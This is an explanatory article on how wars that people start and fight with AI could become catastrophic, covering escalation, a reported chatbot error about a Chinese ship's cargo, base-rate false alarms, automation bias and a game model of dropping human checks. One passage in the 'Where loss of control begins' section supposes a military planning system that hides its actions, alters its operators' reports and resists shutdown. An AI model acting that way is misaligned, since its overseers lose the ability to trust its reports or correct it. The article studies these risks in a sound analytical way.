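# Catastrophic risk from wars that people start and fight with advanced AI

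## What makes a war an AI catastrophe if no AI wants it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, choose targets and guide weapons, and these uses are growing quickly. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" to spread AI tools across the department, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. AI can contribute to a catastrophic war without developing its own aims or escaping human control, the dangers that discussions of AI catastrophe often focus on. Governments can quarrel over territory or prestige as they always have, and people can give every order to fight, but AI may still make the difference between a crisis that passes and a war that kills hundreds of millions.

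A war that people start is an AI catastrophe if AI changes how it starts, spreads or kills, and the result is catastrophic. If two armies use AI in a war that would have run the same course without it, AI is not part of the cause. AI can matter even if it is never used in combat, because it can change what leaders hope for and fear. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin describes three ways AI could cause or worsen a war. Faster weapons development could make the future look all-or-nothing, so that governments see more at stake in a contest between great powers (states able to fight a major war far beyond their own region, today mainly the United States, China and Russia). AI could help people invent weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated systems could also miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a crisis escalates without anyone intending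 it.

Such a war could also begin small. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) model the risk that a regional war draws in the great powers as a product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposing sides, how often their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm things down fail. If diplomacy and caution defuse 95 of every 100 dangerous confrontations, five escalate; if AI lowers that to 90, ten escalate, and the risk doubles even if the other factors stay the same. These figures are only illustrative, as the paper judges the direction of AI's effect on the factors but does not measure its size. They think AI adds to the pressure to escalate and makes attempts to calm things down more likely to fail, rather than creating a new way for a small war to become a large one. The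 proxy wars of the Cold War never became open war between the superpowers, which they attribute partly to direct communication and to leaders having hours to decide.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" here means a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, counting deaths from hunger and disease caused by the fighting. Today that is more than 800 million people. This threshold is a convention, and it is well above the death toll of any war on record. The Second World War, the deadliest so far, killed roughly 3 per cent of the people then alive. A regional war in which AI-guided drones killed two million people would be an atrocity, but the threshold is 400 times higher. In practice, this limits the subject to wars with large nuclear arsenals or weapons of similar reach. Smaller wars are included mainly because they might lead to a larger one.

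A war could be a catastrophe without causing extinction. One that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. Martin also uses the term existential catastrophe, which means humanity's irreversible loss of its long-term potential. Extinction would certainly qualify, but whether a war that killed a tenth of humanity would qualify depends on what the survivors managed to rebuild. Evidence that AI makes nuclear war more likely therefore supports a claim about catastrophe, but a claim about extinction needs further argument.

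### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that people used AI unethically, for instance by forging a video to disrupt politics or turning a drone into a mobile bomb. Accidents happened when systems behaved in ways nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, where a person misused the tool or a machine failed. They proposed also taking a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make choices.

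Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to cause the war because interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as intended, though historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving. Under their test, the source of a risk is structural if the risk would have stayed about the same had one person acted differently, for example if a malicious user had had better motives or a careless engineer had been more patient.

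The pressures people work under can also make the machines they build less safe. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Armed forces compete for higher stakes than car makers do, and no higher authority can punish a state for neglecting safety in a weapons programme, as a domestic regulator can punish a company.

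A catastrophic war of this kind is largely structural, in that each government may behave sensibly given what it knows and fears, and each AI system may do what its makers built it to do. But the label is contested. Martin classifies war as misuse, arguing that human decisions are the main cause. Calling a problem structural can also suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, as AI safety researcher Rohin Shah roughly argued in a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. Leaders who choose war are responsible for it. The structural view is most useful for explaining how often dangerous crises arise and how hard they are to stop. A single careful officer may prevent the worst in one crisis, but if such crises arise every year, someone has to do so each time.

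A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote, keeps the structural category, splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes, and lists misuse as the fourth area of risk. A misaligned system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, while a mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it. Shah and colleagues deliberately use "knowing" in a loose sense. Structural risks are harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, which nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls. Shah and colleagues warn that the four areas overlap, and they set structural risks aside because these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

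General surveys of AI risk tend to omit war for a similar reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks, and has no chapter on war between states.

### How conflicts escalate, and what nuclear weapons change

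Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side considers significant. It is deliberate when the side that acts knows how the other side will see the action. For example, Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917 even though its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war. They gambled that Britain would collapse first.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the people behind it do not expect the other side to see it as a serious escalation. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces in Korea pushed north towards the Chinese border. American leaders thought they were finishing a war against North Korea, but Chinese leaders saw a threat to China and sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

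Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. One night in August 1940, German bomber crews missed their targets and hit central London, against Hitler's orders. British aircraft bombed Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany made London the main target of its air campaign.

Nuclear weapons make all such errors more dangerous, and for decades they have also given governments a strong reason to avoid them. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat that if a state is attacked, enough of its weapons will survive to destroy the attacker. The ability to carry out that threat after a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers, and by keeping their nuclear command and control intact, meaning the sensors, communications, people and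 procedures through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power can gain by striking first. War is still possible under it, but Horowitz, a political scientist, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war should then come only if someone deliberately chooses it because core interests are at stake. Neither side feels pushed to fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

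That balance depends on belief as well as on hardware, so even software that works perfectly can create a structural danger. Suppose country A builds a system to track country B's mobile missile launchers, purely to limit the damage if war ever comes. B finds out and readies its missiles to launch faster, so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them on the ground. A sees the higher readiness and prepares to strike sooner. Both governments have acted defensively, but in the next crisis both will have less time and more reason to shoot first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use nuclear stability as their leading example because AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if the fighting involved no AI. They leave open how plausible the scenario is. Horowitz finds reasonable arguments on both sides and no evidence that could decide between them this early in the adoption of AI.

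### Where loss of control begins

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared published definitions and found that they differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on systems that actively undermine control, where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible, and distinguishes these scenarios from the ordinary errors of present-day AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes cases in which people passively cede control. Three cases show the boundary between loss of control and human-made war.

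A chatbot could misread a cargo list and lead officers to believe that a merchant ship carries parts for nuclear weapons. Something close to this happened to US forces in the spring of 2026, according to a CNN report relayed by Hindustan Times. The chatbot's answer was false, but it served no purpose of the chatbot's own. People chose to trust the answer and prepared to act on it, and they were able to stop. If they had gone ahead and a war had followed, people would have started it because of bad information.

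An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. If an autonomous drone attacks a bus that its software has classed as a troop carrier, it is carrying out its operators' task badly, and they can still ground the rest of the fleet. The operators have not lost control of the fleet, although for the people on the bus nobody was in control. Less autonomous weapons have failed in similar ways. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on their own side because they had false confidence in the system that told friend from foe. Horowitz cites this as an example of people trusting a machine too much.

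The last case is a military planning system that pursues an aim against its operators. It might conceal what it is doing, alter the reports they read and resist being switched off. This is the only case outside the subject, because the danger comes from a system working against the people who run it rather than from human choices and errors, including errors about machines. In the terms of Shah and colleagues, the chatbot and the drone made mistakes, while the planning system is misaligned. The size of the harm doesn't affect this classification, since a misread cargo list could in principle set off a nuclear war and operators might catch a disobedient system on its first day. Some situations blur the distinction, especially when commanders keep their formal authority but no longer exercise it.

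### Five routes to catastrophe

Even if no AI system disobeys, people could arrive at a catastrophic war by five routes. Officers could believe a false report that AI helped to produce and send forces to respond to something that never happened. Rivals who each fear that the slower side will lose could automate their responses, until their systems react to one another faster than anyone can intervene, which analysts call a flash war. Staff who consult language models in a crisis could receive advice that favours harsher action than they would have chosen on their own. AI that helps to find submarines and mobile missiles could weaken second-strike capability, or only the belief in it, which may be enough to make a frightened government strike early. And a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI could start a preventive war before its own position weakens. These routes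 can combine in a single crisis, since a false report of an attack is far more dangerous when the government receiving it already doubts that its missiles would survive one.

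## How could a mistaken AI report start a war?

A mistaken report is dangerous if people who can order an attack believe it. Armed forces now write many of their reports with the help of decision-support systems, software that gathers or interprets information or makes recommendations while a person formally decides. That person may be a general choosing where to send a fleet, but is more often an analyst summarising a file that a general will read later.

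### What armed forces use AI for now

Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aimed to give the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at every level of secrecy, according to the memo quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. Many of them use GenAI.mil, a secure chatbot platform. The department was already rolling it out when an analyst discussed it on Fox News (CSET, *Military expert gives insight on Department of War's new AI tool*, 2025). Hegseth promoted it for research, formatting documents and analysing video (The New Republic, *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*). Within five months, more than 1.3 million people had used it and typed in tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*.

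Most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with combat. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is much closer to the fighting. Its originator wanted something like Google Earth for war, in which an officer could click on a dot, get its coordinates and aim at them. All the US combatant commands, which run American military operations, now have Maven, according to a speaker in a Carnegie Endowment recording who has written a book about the system. The United States went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and Hegseth later said that its forces were using "every tool of AI" there. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned whether such tools are reliable enough to help choose and strike targets.

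Outsiders have difficulty telling what part these tools play when a strike goes wrong. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school at Minab in southern Iran and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. American newspapers reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry suggested that US forces were responsible and had used out-of-date targeting data. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of the base. Those reports did not establish that AI had selected the school. An old database entry can mislead a human planner without any AI, but software that uses the same entry will repeat the mistake faster.

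China's armed forces want similar tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems that would search news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension abroad. Others were for targeting tools, including software to match intelligence from several sources automatically by location. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the army was experimenting rather than buying finished systems. The study covers only unclassified documents and shows what the army wanted to buy, which may differ from what it now uses.

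Probasco and colleagues found that the Chinese military sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. An officer who is given the system for this reason is poorly placed to overrule it when it is wrong. Probasco and colleagues also warn that governments that rely on AI to interpret events may find it harder to signal their intentions to each other in a crisis. For example, a Chinese commander might receive a forecast of an attack when a US ship is only on a routine patrol.

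### The Chinese ship

The best-known case of an AI error reaching a military operation occurred in the US military in spring 2026, when an AI misread a cargo list. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was dangerous because the US had gone to war vowing that Iran would never have nuclear weapons.

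The report began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. The second use of AI therefore made the chatbot's answer look as though someone had checked it, without checking it.

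Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. CNN had four sources for this, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said that armed troops were getting ready to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation. They found that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

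All of this comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to AFP for *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was commercial or government-made. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

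TechRadar notes that it is also unclear what checks the report had passed before it reached the people preparing the boarding. If a required review caught the error, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if it was caught only because one officer happened to have doubts, the next false report may get through. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI output before anyone acts on it. One source said the ship was not an isolated case.

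An analyst could have misread the manifest without a chatbot, and intelligence services made similar mistakes long before they had chatbots. In 1993 the United States wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. AI seems to have made the 2026 error quicker to make and harder to notice. One of CNN's sources described the effect as getting "to a bad idea faster". The chatbot's answer was well organized, and it looked more credible because it drew on secret sources.

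### Did it almost start a war?

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second claim is harder to accept than the first, because if nobody had checked the report, it would have led to a boarding, and several more things would have had to go wrong before a war began. Someone would probably have had to die, or the Chinese navy would have had to intervene. Beijing would also have had to choose force over a protest or economic retaliation, Washington would have had to strike back, and both would have had to reject diplomats' offers of a way out. The Maritime Executive made the more defensible claim that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

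Other boardings that spring did not lead to war with China. In April the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports, and by late that month its forces had boarded at least four merchant ships, according to AP's *US military says it boarded cargo ship suspected of heading to Iran* (2026). The closest comparison is the *Touska*, an Iranian-flagged cargo ship that had recently called at the Chinese port of Zhuhai. An American destroyer warned it for about six hours, then fired into its engine room, and Marines took it over. China's foreign ministry criticised the interception and called the situation sensitive and complex, according to Fox News' *China-linked route exposed after US seizes Iran-bound ship with suspected dual-use cargo* (2026). Beijing might have reacted more strongly if armed Americans had boarded a Chinese ship.

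Past clashes between China and the United States also ended short of war. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged plane landed on a Chinese airfield, where China held its crew of 24 for nearly two weeks. China is far stronger now, and a collision in peacetime differs from a boarding during a war. Still, governments that want to avoid war have usually kept a single incident from starting one.

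When Marines boarded the *Blue Star III* in April, they searched it, confirmed that it was not bound for Iran and released it. A similar search of the Chinese ship would also have shown that it carried no nuclear components, and Washington could have apologised, though an apology is harder to give and to accept once people have been killed.

The existing policy may nonetheless have made it easier to act on a false report. The military had announced that it would seize contraband from merchant ships "regardless of location" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. forces board a sanctioned oil tanker in the Indian Ocean*, 2026). Under such a policy, a commander who receives a report of nuclear components does not need a new decision from the president on whether ships may be boarded at all. If the episode had gone ahead and ended in fighting, it would have been inadvertent escalation, because the Americans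 involved thought they were only enforcing a blockade.

### False alarms with less time to check

Such corrections are much harder to make after a warning of nuclear attack. A missile fired from one continent at another takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Nobody can board a missile to inspect it, so leaders have only minutes to judge the warning from sensor data and what their staff tell them.

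On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the data directly from the satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack and ended the alert within minutes.

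On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Relations were very tense, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people aboard. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and imperfect. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

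The Americans in 1979 had a second source of data that did not share the first one's fault. Petrov had no such confirmation at first, so he relied on his judgement and his distrust of the equipment. The analyst with the manifest either lacked both of these safeguards or did not use them. A modern system might also have given Petrov a language model's fluent explanation of why an enemy would open with only five missiles, which is harder to dismiss than a flashing light.

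Governments have made non-binding commitments to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that these commitments overlook a subtler problem, that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions. It recommends that governments examine the ordinary sensors and intelligence systems that feed into nuclear decisions as well as the nuclear systems themselves. The report on the Chinese ship came from one of these ordinary sources. During a nuclear crisis, a similar report, such as one of a convoy carrying warheads to their launchers, could shape a president's choice without passing through any system that the commitments cover.

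Air defence crews have even less time. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

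Crews also make such mistakes with systems that leave more of the work to them. In December 2024, during an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet that its crew had identified as a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The two aviators ejected and survived. The carrier group's first sign that something was seriously wrong came when its legal officer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, according to Air Force Times (2025). Someone then radioed the ship to stop shooting. The Navy's inquiry described a series of failures, none of which depended on a chatbot.

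### How readily people believe a machine

People can catch an AI's error only if they are willing to doubt the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Either could do harm in a crisis, since an officer who ignores an AI's correct report that an alarm is false is as dangerous as one who believes its false warning of an attack.

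Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised telling aircraft apart, then judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After a first answer, some received a suggestion, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The experimenters also varied whether they described the system as thoroughly tested. They measured trust in each source by how often people switched to match its suggestion.

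People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the system's testing was described.

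The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained officers might be more careful, or they might defer more because their service has told them to. The result is still a concern for a department that gave chatbots to more than a million people in five months, because many of those users will know only a little about AI. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to AI tools may be more inclined to trust them, and that the technology adds to the pressure to produce reports quickly. Their point about younger analysts fits the experiment only if frequent use does not bring real understanding, which neither source establishes.

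Training and rules can also change how people behave. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, compares two American air defence systems. The army had come to rely on the Patriot's automatic mode, while the navy kept its crews more closely involved in running Aegis, the system on its cruisers and destroyers. They concluded that an organisation's habits matter as much as the design of the machine. A month after the paper was published, the *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down the navy jet. One failure does not refute the comparison, but it shows that a closely involved crew can still fire on its own side.

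### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even people without bias would struggle to judge a warning well, because an alarm's reliability depends on how rare the event is. Suppose a system watches for attacks, and 1 in every 10,000 of its readings comes from a real attack. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless readings. Most people would call that a good system and believe its alarms.

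Out of a million readings, 100 involve a real attack, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, but the system raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of them, which is 9,999 readings. So only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 per cent, are right. If *p* is the share of readings with a real attack behind them, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless *f* is tiny too.

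A second check helps a lot, but only if it can fail in different ways from the first. The table shows what happens when officers act only on alarms that every check confirms, assuming each check is as good as the first.

| Checks behind the alarm | Real attacks confirmed, per million readings | False alarms remaining | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
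| Two systems that use the same data and make the same errors | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two systems that share a tenth of their false alarms | 98 | about 1,090 | 8% |
| Two independent systems | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three independent systems | 97 | 1 | 99% |

The figures are invented, and real missile warning systems raise far fewer false alarms. But in the third row, a second system that is independent nine times out of ten leaves ten times as many false alarms as a fully independent one, so even a small loss of independence can make a second system much less useful. The officers in 1979 could rely on their second source because a training exercise in the computers could not affect what the radars picked up.

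A crisis also changes the calculation. If a real attack lies behind 1 in 100 readings instead of 1 in 10,000, the same single alarm is right half the time, so leaders are correct to take warnings more seriously when war is likely. But fear can raise their estimate of *p* while the true figure stays the same. People would have doubted the claim about the Chinese ship more in a quiet year. However, American intelligence was already interested in the ship's manifest, so the chance of finding something was higher than for an ordinary cargo ship, though outsiders cannot estimate how much higher.

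Independent checks are hard to find in intelligence work because many analysts draw on the same material. Ship-tracking data is one example. The shipping expert Salvatore Mercogliano told AP that ships evading the blockade could fake their reported locations. Chinese companies say they use ship and flight data to follow American forces, and one claimed to have located more than 100 US warships early in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US officials doubt some of these companies' claims. If two AI systems read the same faked position, a commander may wrongly take the second report as confirmation of the first.

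An enemy can exploit this. The Chinese military has requested tools for making and detecting deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of images, video or speech. If five news sites carry the same forged video, an AI system that counts the sites may treat it as five independent confirmations. The Pentagon had deals with several AI suppliers by May 2026, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Buying models from several companies gives only partial protection, because models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistakes.

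The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times covered the ship in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. In the article, Tian Feng, former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the old intelligence practice of checking information against several sources. That is good advice if the sources are independent. For the ship, a useful second check might have been the loading records at the last port or an inspector who had seen the cargo. Asking another chatbot about the same manifest would have been close to the case in the second row of the table.

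### When better AI would help

AI is improving quickly, and better systems could make false alarms less common than they were before anyone used AI. The Maritime Executive notes that newer models invent facts less often than older ones. In the example, cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would raise the chance that a single alarm is right from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, the same improvement as a second independent check would bring. AI could also do some of the checking. A system that compared every claim in a draft with the original documents, and marked any that lacked support, might have stopped the ship report before the analyst passed it on. Human analysts also get tired and misread manifests, so AI should be judged against their record.

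A designer can always cut false alarms by making a warning system less sensitive, but the system then misses more real attacks. Armed forces usually fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, so if AI makes the system more accurate, they are likely to use some of that improvement to catch fainter signals. The number of false alarms may therefore fall less than the technology would allow.

The error rate also has to fall faster than use grows for the number of false reports to decrease. If AI becomes ten times more accurate and analysts consult it twenty times as often, the number of false reports doubles. GenAI.mil received tens of millions of prompts in five months, so one dangerously wrong answer per million would mean tens of them in that time. Most would not lead to a conflict, just as the report on the Chinese ship did not, but each time someone would have to catch the error.

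A system that is accurate in peacetime may be less accurate in a war, because rivals will try to deceive it and the situations that matter most are ones it has rarely or never handled. There has been no nuclear war, so nobody can test a warning system on real examples of one. When a tool is right 999 times in a row, its users stop checking it, and an error then spreads further than it would with a worse tool. Better AI reduces the danger if people keep checking as carefully as before, or if a separate system checks for them.

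Checking an AI's report takes time, which AI could in principle free up. If a chatbot does a day's reading in a minute, commanders can spend the rest of the day checking its answer. They will do so only if they believe it is safe to wait, and the Pentagon says it is adopting these tools to make decisions faster than its rivals.

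## Why would rivals let machines act faster than people can check?

How safe it is to wait for human approval depends partly on whether the other side waits too. Suppose two hostile warships meet. One fires as soon as its software identifies a target, and the other waits ten seconds for an officer's approval. The second ship may sink before its officer can approve a shot. Both captains might therefore remove the approval step, even if they would prefer that both ships kept it.

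### The delegation game

A simple game shows how this can happen. Two rival states each choose whether to keep a human check, which requires a person's approval before a weapon fires, or to drop it and let the machine act. Neither knows what the other has chosen. The table gives one state's payoffs in two versions of the game. The numbers are invented, and higher payoffs are better.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if speed matters most | Payoff if control matters most |
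|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the check | Keeps the check | 3 | 4 |
| Drops the check | Keeps the check | 4 | 3 |
| Keeps the check | Drops the check | 1 | 1 |
| Drops the check | Drops the check | 2 | 2 |

When speed matters most, a state whose rival keeps the check scores 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If the rival drops the check, the state scores 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. Dropping the check scores higher either way, so the state doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. Both states end up with 2, though each could have had 3 if both had kept the check. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

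When control matters most, a state prefers mutual restraint to being the only one to delegate, perhaps because its leaders dislike owning weapons that can fire without them. Its best choice is then to match its rival. If *q* is the probability that the rival keeps its check, keeping one's own has an expected value of 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and dropping it has an expected value of 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Keeping the check is better only if *q* is above one half. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival keeping its check will therefore drop its own, even though it would most like both sides to keep theirs.

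Restraint can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma if the states play it repeatedly and each threatens to drop its check permanently if the other does. Cheating then gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so a government has no reason to cheat if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But the threat works only if each side can see the other cheat. Satellites can count missile silos, but the requirement for an officer's approval may be a software setting, which satellites can't see and a navy can change on the first day of a war.

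### Why commanders might refuse

Armed forces also have selfish reasons to keep people in charge. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz objects that militaries in many alarming scenarios act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and the difficulty of proving AI reliable is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. Leaders also dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. Horowitz writes mainly about nuclear forces, where both motives are strongest.

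The game can include this objection by subtracting *c*, the harm a state expects from its own machines' mistakes, from both payoffs for dropping the check. In the prisoner's dilemma, a *c* of 0.5 doesn't change the state's choice, because delegating still yields 3.5 rather than 3 if its rival keeps the check, and 1.5 rather than 1 if its rival delegates. If *c* is 1.5, delegating yields 2.5 rather than 3 and 0.5 rather than 1, so the state keeps its check whatever its rival does. The objection therefore holds as long as the machines are unreliable enough and commanders know it.

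As AI improves, governments have less to lose from letting it act unchecked, so this protection weakens over time. A government also considers mainly its own losses, such as wasted missiles and friendly fire, although a war that began by mistake would hurt its rival and many other countries too. Horowitz accepts that governments can also face pressure to let machines act faster. If AI speeds up conventional war, they may fear losing so fast that they have no time for a reasoned decision. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, similarly argues that one military's faster decisions push its adversaries to build similar systems to keep up, which leaves everyone less time for judgement.

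### Missile defence, cyber operations and drones

Neither version of the game fits missile defence well. A fast anti-ship missile that comes over the horizon can reach its target in about half a minute, so a ship may need an automatic mode even if the enemy's officers approve every launch by hand. Shooting down a missile also does no further damage to the attacker, so it gives the attacker little reason to retaliate. In a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Junichi Fukuda judged the risk of escalation from such systems relatively low when a person watches and can step in. The exception is when a system misidentifies its target, as the Patriot batteries in Iraq did when they shot down friendly aircraft.

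Cyber operations come closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Attack software works at machine speed, so Fukuda expects defenders to leave people out of the decision. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI to be in cyberwarfare. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that logistics slow physical warfare but not attacks on computers. A rival's settings are also especially hard to observe in cyber operations.

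Blocking an intrusion is mostly harmless, but "hacking back", in which a defender traces an attack and strikes its source, can harm bystanders. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so an automatic counterattack could hit a hospital in a neutral country. Defense One (2015) called hacking back technically feasible but extremely challenging, and said that it was not American policy.

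Most drones fly slowly enough for a person to approve each attack. But an enemy can jam the radio link, and then the commander must choose between a drone that finishes the attack by itself and one that does nothing. An army with 10,000 drones in the air also can't give each its own pilot. During a war, then, each side has strong reasons to let its drones attack without approval, whether or not the other side does. The second version of the game seems to fit a peacetime standoff better, since neither navy gains much from a drone that might fire at the other's ships without orders.

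### How far autonomy has gone

Autonomous weapons are older than the current wave of AI. Since 1980, the US Navy has used Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without further orders. In the 1980s and 1990s, Israel developed the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. Both rely on targets that are easy to recognise. Telling a troop carrier from a bus is much harder, but recent AI has made armed forces more willing to try.

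The Pentagon is now trying to do this on a large scale. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) includes Swarm Forge, a project to develop new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Agent Network, a project to build AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the project descriptions were brief and suggested that Swarm Forge might include AI that coordinates defences against missiles and drone swarms at superhuman speed.

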